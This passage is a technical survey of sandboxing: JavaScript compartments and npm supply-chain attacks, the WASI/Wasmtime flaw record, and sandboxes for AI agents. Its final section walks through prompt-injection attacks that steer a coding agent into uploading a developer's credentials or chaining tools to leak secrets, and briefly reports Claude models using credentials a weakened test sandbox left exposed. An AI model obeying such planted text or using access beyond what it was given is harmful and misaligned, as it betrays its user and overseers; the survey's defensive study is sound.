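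Salesforce introduced a related system called Locker in 2017 to separate components from different suppliers on the same page. Locker gave each supplier's code restricted substitutes for the page's objects, which caused problems for libraries that expected the real ones. In about 2022 Salesforce began replacing Locker with Lightning Web Security, which runs each supplier's code with its own set of built-in objects and puts a membrane between that code and the page. A library can change its built-ins without affecting other suppliers' code, so Salesforce no longer needs to freeze them. The new system still controls which references cross the boundary, but it drops some of Locker's restrictions so that more existing code will run.

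### The state of the standard

TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, moves proposals through stages, ending at stage 4 when a feature is finished. In 2025 the compartments proposal was still at stage 1, which means the committee had only agreed to explore the idea. ShadowRealm, which Salesforce helped develop, had reached stage 2.7, where the design is complete but still needs tests. ShadowRealm gives code a fresh set of built-ins and allows only functions and simple values to cross the boundary, so it is closer to Salesforce's newer approach than to SES.

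Because the JavaScript standard doesn't include compartments, SES has to imitate them with older language features and search each program's text for expressions it must block. Agoric avoids some of this work by running contracts on XS, a small JavaScript engine with compartments built in. MetaMask can't do the same because it has to work in the browsers its users already have.

### The npm attack of September 2025

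The malicious version of chalk was part of a larger attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Breakdown* (2025) counts 18 affected packages, which together had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week. Many of those downloads come from automated builds, and the malicious versions were available only briefly, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people were at risk.

Fortuna, in *The npm chalk and debug attack proves again*, found only $924.91 in the attacker's wallets. Fortuna thinks people noticed the attack quickly because the attacker put the same code in every package and that code caused errors on older systems without `fetch`. The small loss is therefore not evidence that LavaMoat worked.

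MetaMask's use of LavaMoat would have restricted a malicious version of the chalk package inside the wallet. But this malware mainly attacked websites, where it changed payments before they reached the wallet. MetaMask's precautions did not automatically protect those sites, whose developers would have had to use LavaMoat themselves. GitLab's *GHSA-qj3p-xc97-xw74* (2025) warns that websites installing MetaMask's own development kit during a two-and-a-half-hour period might have received the malicious version of another package, debug.

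The security company Blockaid claims in its *Attack Report* that it protected people by immediately blocking most of the attacker's addresses for its partners. A blocklist like this works only after somebody has identified the addresses.

### Later attacks and installation scripts

npm packages can include scripts that run during installation, before the application starts. Cornelissen and Balliu collected 1,635 malicious packages that fitted their study, and 1,594 of them attacked at installation. A compartment around the package offers no protection against this. LavaMoat has a separate tool, allow-scripts, which controls which packages may run installation scripts. Luker (2025), in *MetaMask Security Report*, recommended LavaMoat for this purpose after attackers compromised the build tool Rspack.

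The distinction mattered in several attacks in 2026. In July, a malicious version of the jscrambler package stole cloud credentials, wallet data and the settings of AI coding tools. Installing the package was enough to run the malware, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). Only allow-scripts could have stopped it, and only if the developer hadn't already approved the package's scripts.

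In August an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and added malware to keyv and eight related packages, as Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* reports. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes credential-stealing malware spreading across hundreds of packages. Earlier versions of this malware ran at installation, so allow-scripts was probably the more relevant defence here too.

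A package that is malicious from the start has no harmless earlier version from which to generate a policy. LavaMoat would list whatever permissions it found in the malware's code, and a developer would have to notice that the permissions looked suspicious. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on eight such packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

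In November attackers released malicious versions of bee-js, a package for working with the Swarm storage network, and of the Swarm Desktop application (Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026)). bee-js presumably needs network access, so a LavaMoat policy would have left the malware some way to communicate. LavaMoat couldn't have helped people who downloaded the malicious Swarm Desktop, because whoever controls a whole application also controls its policy.

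Cornelissen and Balliu found an example of this limit when they tested NodeShield on 67 malware samples. NodeShield could stop 66 of them, although in some cases only if the developer gave the package fewer permissions than its code requested. It couldn't stop node-ipc, whose harmless version already had access to files and the network. Only five of the samples attacked at installation, so the high success rate doesn't apply to npm malware in general.

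### Bypasses and fixes

Researchers at the security company OtterSec found several ways around MetaMask's defences, which Halltari and Obici describe. In 2023, others found a flaw in SES itself, CVE-2023-39532.

| Affected part | Type of flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check for MetaMask plug-ins | A later step could change a request after the check had approved it | MetaMask moved the check after that step |
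| LavaMoat's build tool | A step after the syntax check changed the code, which could let a package escape its wrapper | MetaMask added a second syntax check in under two days |
| Removal of dangerous functions from the page | A new browser frame or window comes with its own copies | MetaMask added a tool called Snow, but OtterSec bypassed it too |
| SES's search for forbidden `import` expressions | The search missed one way of writing them | The developers corrected the search |

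The build tool and `import` flaws resemble those in Caja's parser. Compartments in the standard would remove much of this risk.

The browser frames are a harder problem. A package that may use `document` can change the page, and many kinds of change create a new frame. The reference to `document` therefore gives the package much more authority than the policy suggests, just as Java's `File` objects gave access to far more than one file. Snow tries to restrict every new frame before an attacker can use it. Weizman, who works at MetaMask, admits that covering every case may be impossible without help from browsers, and MetaMask has proposed a browser feature to restrict new frames reliably.

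Halltari and Obici concluded that an attacker could have combined the build tool flaw with the frame flaw to get the user's encrypted keys. The attacker would first have had to compromise one of MetaMask's packages, and there is no sign that anyone did. Obici also reports that an OtterSec audit in late 2024 found more bypasses in LavaMoat's plug-in for Webpack, a newer build tool.

Developers have continued to find mistakes in the server version of LavaMoat. In May 2026 they changed it to check the policy before running a package's dependency, not after. Snyk's vulnerability database lists no direct vulnerabilities for the *lavamoat* releases around that time, so such counts probably leave out some relevant fixes.

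### Speed, broken packages and upkeep

There are few good measurements of LavaMoat's effect on speed. In one benchmark, WebAssembly code ran about three times slower than normal in MetaMask's plug-in sandbox, and the tester suspected that the cause was SES freezing a type of array. Ordinary wallet code probably slows down much less.

Tests of similar systems give a rough idea of how per-package restrictions affect performance and compatibility. NodeShield increased servers' response times by less than 2% but their memory use by 43% to 251%, and its extra work at startup made some short programs take several times as long to run. It was compatible with 83 of the 86 packages and applications tested. LavaMoat probably breaks more, since Cornelissen and Balliu say it gives stronger guarantees but requires code to stay within a subset of JavaScript. Ferreira, Jia and colleagues tested a lighter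 system in *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) and measured a slowdown of well under 1%, compared with more than 20% for earlier designs that isolated packages from each other.

LavaMoat's clearest drawbacks are for MetaMask's developers. DESOSA's *MetaMask*, a student project from 2022, reports that building the wallet took about 20 minutes on a laptop and attributes the delay to LavaMoat. Developers must also update LavaMoat's policies when packages change. Until 2026, MetaMask's automated tool did this by running about five builds in parallel. itsyoboieltr (2026) proposed copying the changes from the logs of a failed check instead, which should take seconds.

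Faster updates do not make it easier to judge whether a new permission is reasonable. In six server projects, Cornelissen and Balliu found that a dependency change gave existing packages less than one new permission on average. Adding new packages required more review, with up to 13 permissions per change in one project. This seems manageable for a security team, but a small team might approve everything.

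### Why cryptocurrency companies use it

*Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (Monperrus, 2025) explains why cryptocurrency software is unusually exposed. Developers build wallets from thousands of packages, any of which can normally reach the user's keys, and nobody can reverse a theft. A bank can often cancel a fraudulent payment, and a company that loses customer data may never bear the full cost of the breach. A wallet company therefore has much more reason than either to accept slow builds and regular policy reviews.

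The attackers are also more capable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon linked a North Korean group to the surge in attacks on open-source packages. Stolen cryptocurrency is especially useful to such groups because they can move it without a bank.

Familiarity with the tools probably matters too. MetaMask created LavaMoat for its own wallet, and Agoric employed many of the people who understood SES best. Other companies can reduce their risk with simpler measures, such as pinning package versions so that malicious updates aren't installed automatically. Pinning doesn't limit what a malicious package can do once it is installed, but it needs no policy file and breaks no code.

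## The WebAssembly system interface and its vulnerability record

WebAssembly can isolate code written in C, Rust and many other languages, while Hardened JavaScript protects only programs written in JavaScript. WebAssembly is a compact format for low-level instructions, which a browser or a standalone runtime checks and turns into machine code. A WebAssembly program, called a module, starts with no access to anything outside its own memory. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions that gives modules access to files, clocks and network connections, mostly through handles.

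The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) descends from Capsicum. FreeBSD's kernel enforces Capsicum's rules, but a WebAssembly runtime enforces WASI's rules mostly in its own compiler and libraries. In 2026, people found dozens of errors in those parts of Wasmtime, one of the main runtimes used outside browsers.

### A program that can only compute

If a developer compiles the thumbnail program from the Capsicum section to WebAssembly, the program's memory becomes a single array of bytes. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) explains that the module refers to this memory by 32-bit positions in the array, and to its functions by positions in a table. The module therefore cannot express an address in the memory of the host, the program that runs it.

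The module also has no instruction for opening a file or contacting a server. *WADE* (2026) points out that the module has no ambient access to its surroundings and can only call functions that the host supplies as imports. If the host supplies none, the module can still shrink a picture already in its memory, but a malicious version could do little worse than return the wrong pixels or run forever.

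WebAssembly doesn't fix bugs in the programs it runs. A buffer overflow in C code compiled to WebAssembly can still corrupt neighbouring data in the module's memory, and an attacker may be able to misuse whatever functions the module has. WebAssembly only keeps the damage inside the module, whereas CHERI can also catch the overflow itself.

### Opening one file

The thumbnail program needs to read pictures from a directory called `uploads`. With WASI 0.1, the oldest version still in wide use, this works roughly as follows:

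1. Before the module starts, the host opens `uploads` and puts it in the module's table of handles, for example as number 3. The host also records whether the module may change the directory or write to its files.
2. The module calls `path_open` with the number 3, the name `photo.jpg` and some flags, such as one for reading.
3. The runtime looks up number 3 in the module's table.
4. It compares the flags with the permissions from the first step.
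5. It follows the path and refuses any `..` or symbolic link (a file that points to another path) that leads out of `uploads`. Recent Linux kernels can do this check themselves, with the lookup option that Linux gained in 2020. Elsewhere, a library follows the path one part at a time.
6. The host opens the file and gives the module a new handle for it.

The host process normally keeps all the ambient authority of its account, so if the runtime makes a mistake in the fourth or fifth step, the operating system will usually open the wrong file.

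Programmers rarely see these steps. The C library for WASI still accepts `open("photo.jpg")` and looks for a pre-opened directory that matches the name. This makes porting easier, but every library inside the module can use the same directories.

### From Capsicum to WASI

CloudABI, a project of the company Nuxi, came between Capsicum and WASI. Its programs could run only in something like Capsicum's capability mode. They got a Unix interface without the parts that depend on global names, and received their files and sockets from whoever started them. FreeBSD supported CloudABI directly, but other systems needed a kernel patch or an emulator that provided no security. Its developers abandoned it in 2020 for lack of interest and recommended WASI instead.

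WASI 0.1 took much of its design from CloudABI, including detailed rights for each handle, which later versions replaced with a few simple flags. Both systems required similar changes from developers, so WASI's greater success is probably due more to WebAssembly than to its use of capabilities. Porting a program to CloudABI mainly improved security, whereas with WebAssembly the same compiled file can run on different processors and operating systems, and inside other applications.

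### The component model

Code inside one module shares a memory and a set of handles. The component model lets developers combine separately compiled parts that don't share memory. The Bytecode Alliance, the industry group that maintains Wasmtime, describes the model as a layer on top of core WebAssembly in *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (2026).

A web application could, for example, use another supplier's picture decoder as a component. The decoder's interface would specify that it takes a list of bytes and returns a picture or an error. When the application calls the decoder, the runtime copies the bytes from one memory to the other and checks their types, so no pointer crosses the boundary. The two parts can be written in different languages. Since WASI 0.3, neither part needs to know how the other handles several tasks at once (Bratschi-Kaye, 2026, *The Async Component Model*).

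Components can also pass each other handles to files and other resources. The runtime keeps a separate table of handles for each component. A caller can transfer a handle permanently or lend it for a single call, and the runtime makes sure the recipient returns a lent handle. The application could therefore lend the decoder one open file without giving it the directory. WASI.dev's *WASI P2* adds that one implementation of an interface can replace another, so a developer could also give the decoder an imitation file system.

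WASI is less strict about networking. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3*, a component in version 0.2 had to present a network handle to open a connection, but in version 0.3 it gives only the address. The change probably did little to weaken security, because a component could already get the default network handle by calling a function. In both versions the host can check each address against its own rules, which is closer to a firewall than to a capability. A host can still block the network completely by not supplying the interface.

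Wasmtime lets a host share a directory as read-only, but its command-line tool always grants write permission, according to a vulnerability description on stack.watch, which republishes entries from the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Three versions in use

WASI 0.2, which introduced components, came out in January 2024. WASI 0.3 came out on 11 June 2026, though an older WASI.dev page had listed it for around November 2025. WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3* explains that the old way of waiting for slow operations worked between one component and its host, but failed when components called each other in a chain. Version 0.3 handles waiting in the component model instead. It also removed the old input/output package, so developers have to change existing code.

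By late 2026 WASI 0.3 was the current stable version, but according to WASI.dev, more runtimes still supported WASI 0.1, which was widely used in production. Many deployed programs therefore used WASI's file handles without the component model's separate memories. The component model had not yet reached version 1.0.

### Compiler errors that break memory isolation

A 32-bit offset can refer to 4 GiB of memory, so Wasmtime normally reserves that much address space for each module, even if the module uses only a little. The machine code adds the offset to the start of the reserved area, and the processor stops the program if it touches an unused part. This is fast because most accesses need no separate bounds check, but it depends on the compiler to produce the right instructions, just as IBM i depends on its translator.

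The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 flaws, two of them critical. The Wasmtime team had found 11 of the 12 in three weeks with tools based on large language models. Both critical flaws were compiler errors that could let a module reach memory outside its own. Neither affected Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, on ordinary Intel and AMD processors, the combination most production systems have used.

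One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift's code for ARM processors. Researchers had formally verified the rules that Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions, but as with seL4, the proof covered only the version of the code it described. Nobody had updated the model after a change in version 32. When the team updated it, the verification found the same bug.

More serious errors followed in October. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two flaws in Cranelift with severity scores of 9.9 out of 10:

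- Cranelift numbers the intermediate values in a function and packs these numbers into a limited space. In a large enough function, a number could overflow and refer to the wrong value, so the compiler produced wrong machine code. This affected every type of processor, though only in releases before version 43 and in the long-term version 36.
- On ARM, an instruction that chooses among more than about 256,000 destinations could jump to a place that the module's author controlled.

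Another overflow in Cranelift's jumps followed on 4 December, and OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8. Ordinary programs would rarely contain a function that triggers it, but an attacker can write one deliberately. The danger is therefore greatest for services that compile untrusted modules.

### Path errors that break the file boundary

Several flaws of 2026 concerned the fourth and fifth steps of opening a file.

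| Disclosed | Mistake | What a module could do |
|---|---|---|
| May | The permission check overlooked the flag for emptying a file | Erase the contents of files it could only read |
| July | Hard links and renames skipped the check on file permissions | Overwrite files it could only read |
| October | The path library mishandled symbolic links that end in a slash | Read and write any file open to the host, on macOS and older Linux kernels |
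| October | Renaming a link with a slash at the end followed the link | Move the host's directories into its own, on macOS and FreeBSD |
| November | The check on Windows mishandled a drive letter inside a path | Escape from its directory |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) shows that the first of these was simple. The module called `path_open` with only the "truncate" flag, which empties a file, and requested read permission. Wasmtime should have treated this as writing to the file, but one line of code was missing. Wasmtime's command-line tool was unaffected only because it never makes a directory read-only.

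RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) gives the first slash error a score of 8.8. Linux hosts whose kernel could check the whole path were safe. This suggests that the kernel should do such checks where possible, since a library that does them itself has to handle every peculiarity of each operating system.

Each of these modules held a genuine handle for a directory, not a forged one, and the runtime incorrectly determined what that handle allowed. Zircon's kernel log flaw was similar.

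### Resource exhaustion

A module can also harm its host by using too much memory or processor time. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) describes a systematic search for such attacks. The search used static analysis of several runtimes to look for system functions that consume the host's resources. The resulting attacks used the file system, input and output, and the network, and exhausted the host's resources.

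Wasmtime's developers fixed a group of similar weaknesses in February 2026. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *Wasmtime WASI implementations are vulnerable to guest-controlled resource exhaustion* (2026) explains that Wasmtime hadn't properly limited the resources modules could make the host allocate. The developers turned on suitable limits by default only in version 42 and later, to avoid breaking existing programs.

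Wasmtime limited the number of handles for each component, but a malicious component could get around this limit by creating many smaller components, each with its own allowance. Another error affected "fuel", a budget that a module uses up as it runs. A module could reset the count by making calls in a certain pattern, which let it run for exponentially longer than its fuel should have allowed.

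### What the counts show

stack.watch lists 3 Wasmtime vulnerabilities for 2025 and 62 for 2026, up to mid-November. The security releases of July, October and November 2025 fixed nothing above low severity. The 41 flaws that stack.watch added between 22 October and 13 November 2026 fall roughly into these groups:

| Worst likely effect | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Crash, stall or exhaust the host | 23 |
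| Get around rules for web and network traffic | 6 |
| Escape the memory sandbox | 3 |
| Escape a shared directory | 2 |
| Other, such as small leaks and errors that need a mistake by the host's developer | 7 |

A crash can be a serious problem for a company that runs many customers' modules in one process, but it doesn't expose the customers' data. Only five of the 41 flaws clearly threatened the two main boundaries.

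The twentyfold increase is poor evidence that Wasmtime became more dangerous. Many of the bugs were old, and people found them because they had better tools and searched harder. But new features also contributed. Of the 41 flaws, 22 affected only version 46 (summer 2026) or later, and many of those were in code for WASI 0.3 or in Wasmtime's new garbage collector. Users who needed only basic features could have avoided about half of the flaws by staying on an older, supported version.

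Many bugs may remain after a search stops finding new ones. The April team found nothing new after its second week, but the versions released that April already contained the ARM jump error announced in October. Runtimes with few listed vulnerabilities may simply have had less attention. stack.watch lists three recent flaws in WebAssembly Micro Runtime, a smaller runtime for embedded devices, and two of them could corrupt the host's memory.

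Severity scores can also mislead. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that April's critical ARM flaw didn't affect hosts that kept Wasmtime's default protection against Spectre, a type of processor attack. The totals are uncertain too. The Bytecode Alliance said its 12 advisories in April were triple the number for all of 2025, which implies four for that year, not three.

The count also doesn't show whether anyone installed the fixes. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* lists the distribution's stable and development Wasmtime packages as still vulnerable to the slash error. Wasmtime's developers support most versions for only two months and every twelfth version for two years, so a product that includes an old copy may never get a patch.

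When the developers published October's critical compiler flaws, they had reported no attacks that used them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a cloud company might not notice a successful escape or might keep it private.

Other forms of isolation also had serious flaws that autumn. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a Linux bug let a virtual machine read its host's memory in the live service of the hosting company Vercel. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes a flaw that let code in Docker's sandboxes reach files on a Mac. Nobody seems to have made a fair comparison of these systems, which would require searching each for flaws with similar effort and measuring how much each is used.

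### Edge computing and plug-ins

Wasmtime's best-known use is edge computing, in which a company runs customers' code on servers close to the customers' users. Fastly's Compute platform uses it this way. A module needs neither its own operating system nor its own process, so a server can start a module quickly for each request. Calling a module also avoids the separate processes that made Capsicum awkward for gzip.

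Plug-ins are another common use. Determinate Systems' *WebAssembly* describes how users of Nix, a build tool, can extend the Nix language with code written in a language they choose. Firefox has used WebAssembly since 2021 to isolate several small libraries, including one for fonts. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly and then to machine code, so a bug in the font library is less likely to expose the rest of the browser. Firefox doesn't need WASI's file handles for this, because the library only has to process data.

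Support for WASI doesn't guarantee a secure sandbox. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, has a WASI module, but its developers have long warned users not to rely on it to run untrusted code.

Good recent measurements of the slowdown are scarce. *Not So Fast* (Jangda et al., 2019) found that WebAssembly ran a standard set of processor benchmarks 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome, on average. Compilers have changed a lot since then, and the figures don't cover WASI calls or standalone runtimes such as Wasmtime.

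### What holds back wider use

Many existing programs rely on Unix features that WASI doesn't provide. Version 0.1 had little support for sockets, so a program could use a connection that the host had opened but couldn't open one itself. Version 0.2 let programs open their own. WASI 0.3 lets a component wait for several operations at once, but it didn't add threads that share memory and run on several processor cores. Databases and other programs built around such threads are therefore hard to port.

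WebAssembly has also supported some languages better than others. C and Rust programs manage their own memory, but languages such as Java and Scala rely on a garbage collector, which finds and frees unused objects. *GC and Exceptions in Wasmtime* (Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that these languages originally had to include their own collector in every module, which made the files larger. On 20 July 2026, Wasmtime 47 turned on a shared collector by default.

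Even with a garbage collector, somebody has to adapt each language's libraries. Scala Days' *Cats Go Wasm/WASI* (2026) describes porting a popular group of Scala libraries. Any code that called the platform directly had to change, because components can communicate with the outside only through declared interfaces. The port could run several real applications but was still a prototype. This work resembles taming Java's libraries for Joe-E, except that a WASI port can also let the software run in more places.

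## Capability sandboxes for agent tools and generated code

Developers now use WebAssembly and similar sandboxes to run code for AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Some actions call existing tools, and others run code that the model writes for the task. A capability sandbox can keep both kinds of code away from files and servers they haven't been given access to. It helps less when an attacker tricks the model into misusing access it needs for its task. Two recent designs, CaMeL and TACIT, therefore also control what happens to data after the agent's code has read it.

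### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to read a library's installation guide on the web and save a summary in the project's `notes.txt`. The agent can run shell commands under the developer's account. An attacker has hidden a sentence in the guide that tells AI assistants to find the developer's cloud credentials and upload them to a server. Text planted to make a model act against its user's wishes is called a prompt injection. The model receives the request and the guide as one stream of text. Markers show which part came from the developer, but nothing forces the model to respect them.

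If the model follows the hidden sentence, the agent becomes a confused deputy. It can read credentials that the attacker can't, and the shell runs its commands with the developer's ambient authority. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* describes the same problem for agents with many tools. An injection in any connected source can trigger any tool, because a request that began in an email isn't limited to the email tools.

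The usual capability remedy helps less here than it would have at Tymshare, where it would have left the user without a reference to the billing file. The web page has no references either, but the agent acts on the page's text with references it already holds. A sandbox can reduce the number of those references. To go further, a system has to stop the text from determining how the agent uses the ones that remain.

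### Containers, virtual machines and local sandboxes

If the agent's shell runs in a container that holds only the project folder, the injected command finds no cloud credentials, because the developer's home directory isn't there. But *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project folders can contain secrets too. If the folder contains a database password and the container has internet access for downloading packages, the command can send the password to the attacker. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to break out of than a container, but the command can send the password without breaking out.

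Restricting the container to a few internet addresses would help, but an attacker may be able to use one of the permitted ones. Odersky and colleagues cite a case in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted users' data through Anthropic's own file service.

Most companies nevertheless sell containers or virtual machines for this purpose. InfoQ (2026) describes a crowded market in which E2B and Vercel use small virtual machines and Daytona uses Docker containers. E2B reports that about half of the Fortune 500 have adopted its service, but this figure is the company's own and doesn't show how much authority those customers give their agents.

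Coding agents on a developer's own computer tend to use the operating system's sandboxes. In late 2025, OpenAI's Codex enabled its sandbox by default, using Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Anthropic's Claude Code offered a sandbox that users had to turn on, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap, which sets up namespaces, on Linux. Google's Gemini CLI also left its sandbox off by default and offered a choice of Seatbelt or a container. Vendors change these settings often, so the defaults may have changed by late 2026.

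The Codex and Claude Code sandboxes restricted writing much more than reading, so an injected command could read cloud credentials. Limits on network access were the main obstacle to sending them out. Accessible credentials may be a risk even without an attacker. In test results from November 2026, Claude models sometimes used credentials or files that a deliberately weakened sandbox had left accessible.

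### Wassette's permissions for each tool

Microsoft announced Wassette in August 2025. It runs tools as WebAssembly components in Wasmtime and connects them to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. According to Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*, tools connected through MCP normally run with all the privileges of the program that starts them. A Wassette tool starts with none, and a policy like this one lists what it may use:

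```yaml
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://project/notes/**"
        access: ["read", "write"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "docs.example.org"
```

The user can grant, revoke or reset these permissions without uninstalling the tool. The tool presumably receives files as WASI handles, but the network rule is just a list of host names.

With Wassette, the attack could go as follows:

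1. The agent asks to load a tool for downloading web pages, and the developer confirms.
2. The tool has no network access yet, so the agent asks the developer to let it contact the guide's website.
3. The tool returns the guide, including the hidden sentence.
4. The misled model tells the tool to upload the cloud credentials. The tool can't read the home directory or contact the attacker's server, so the attempt fails.

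This works only if the agent has no other way to act. In Microsoft's demonstration, the user first switches off GitHub Copilot's own tools for fetching and browsing web pages so that Copilot uses the sandboxed one. If the agent still has an ordinary shell, a misled model can use that instead.

The model can also carry data between tools. One tool may be allowed to read the project and another to contact the guide's website. An attacker who controls that website can use the injection to instruct the model to read the database password with the first tool and put it in a web address that the second tool requests. Neither tool exceeds its permissions. Wassette is mainly a defence against faulty or malicious tools, and is much less effective at containing a misled model.

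### Small interpreters and agents without a shell

WebAssembly can also run code that the model writes. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a sandbox for an agent that works with databases. The sandbox uses MicroPython, a small Python interpreter, compiled into a 362 KB WebAssembly module. The agent's Python code runs inside the interpreter and can call only the functions that the host program passes in. For the developer's task, the host could pass in one function that adds text to `notes.txt` and give the code no access to other files. Wasmtime limits the memory, and a fuel budget stops endless loops.

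An AI coding agent wrote the 78 lines of C that connect the interpreter to those functions. Willison argues that if this C code is badly flawed, the worst outcome is that the WebAssembly program fails. That is true only if Wasmtime itself has no exploitable flaw, and its developers fixed dozens in 2026. Willison asked an AI model to escape the sandbox and it failed, but he still calls the package an alpha version and doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

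Monperrus goes further with a prototype coding agent that has no shell. To run anything, the agent must write a program in Rust, compile it to WebAssembly and start it in Wasmtime with a list of directories. The log then records which directories each program could have changed, whereas a logged shell command might have changed almost anything.

However, the model writes the list of directories. A misled model could include the home directory, and the log would only record the request. Monperrus notes that a supervising program could reject any directory outside the project, and the prototype would need such a check to stop this attack. The agent's tools for reading and editing files also run outside WebAssembly, so they need separate restrictions.

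### Cloudflare's passed-in bindings

Cloudflare runs customers' programs on servers around the world. Its September 2025 article *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, proposed that an agent write short programs that call its tools, instead of requesting each call separately. They argue that models write code better than tool calls because they have seen far more real code than examples of tool calls. Intermediate results also needn't all pass through the model.

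Each program runs in its own isolate, a separate instance of Chrome's V8 engine. The host passes in objects called bindings, much as it passes endowments to an SES compartment. In the developer's task, the program might call `env.NOTES.save(summary)`, which goes to the host, and the host writes the file. The usual functions for contacting the internet don't work, so the program can reach only the services behind its bindings.

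Bindings also protect credentials. If a service requires an API key, the host keeps the key and adds it to each request. Cloudflare explains that the generated code receives a function for making requests but has no access to the key. An injected program therefore can't leak the key, but it can still use the function to do whatever the key allows.

Much therefore depends on how narrow the bindings are. Varda, Pai and Gupta give the example of a chat room object with methods for reading, subscribing and posting in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*. Their sample task only summarizes past messages, but if one of those messages contained an injection, the agent's program could also post to the room. A developer could prevent this by passing in an object that can only read, as with the append-only log. Varda and colleagues consider this easier than filtering web requests, because a filter has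 to interpret every request correctly to decide whether to allow it.

Isolates start in a few milliseconds and use a few megabytes of memory, whereas Varda and colleagues say that containers typically take hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes. Starting a fresh sandbox for each program therefore adds little delay, and it prevents anything from one task from remaining for the next. However, isolates are a weaker barrier than virtual machines because V8 has more security bugs than the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds further defences and installs V8 patches within hours.

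### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Restricting the agent's tools still leaves a model that reads an attacker's text and then chooses what to do next. Debenedetti and colleagues changed this in CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. For the developer's request, the planning model would write a program like this:

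```python
guide = fetch("https://docs.example.org/install")
summary = reading_model("Summarize the steps", guide)
write_file("notes.txt", summary)
```

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole program before anything downloads the guide.
2. CaMeL's own Python interpreter runs the program and fetches the guide.
3. The reading model receives the guide and produces a summary. It has no tools, so it can't act on the hidden sentence.
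4. The interpreter records which values depend on the guide.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call's arguments and their origins against a security policy.

The injection can spoil the summary, but it can't add a line of code that uploads the credentials. The policy covers a different danger, that the program itself leaks data. For example, it can stop the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

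CaMeL attaches labels called "capabilities" to values. The labels describe where a value came from and who may see it, but they don't let their holder use a resource, so they aren't capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. CaMeL still addresses the confused deputy problem, because the user's request determines which actions are possible and a web page supplies only data.

If the task changes slightly and the developer asks the agent to carry out the guide's instructions, the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the page that contains the steps.

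### Task success, attack success and cost

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. It originally had 629 security tests, each combining a task with an injection, and later versions have 949. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

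CaMeL did less well in a later test with smaller models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 models with public weights, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows some of the results over 13,935 attacks. Tokens, the pieces of text that models process, largely determine the cost of running a model.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
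|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it also prevented more than half of the work, mainly because small models often failed to write a program that its interpreter could run. One model failed in 68% of runs. Each failure led to more attempts, which raised the cost.

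CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, also fixes the list of state-changing actions before the agent reads any outside data. It then allows such an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target exactly, so an attacker can't use a web page to add a new recipient. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so a weak model can fail at the task but can't loosen the rules. However, CapLite completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

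Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five commercial models on a benchmark in which several agents cooperate on professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers also had to describe each tool's output format, because the planning model must write code to handle results it never receives.

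CaMeL can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, measured an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo run with CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 11 seconds without a defence. On a Llama model, the times were 105 and 14 seconds.

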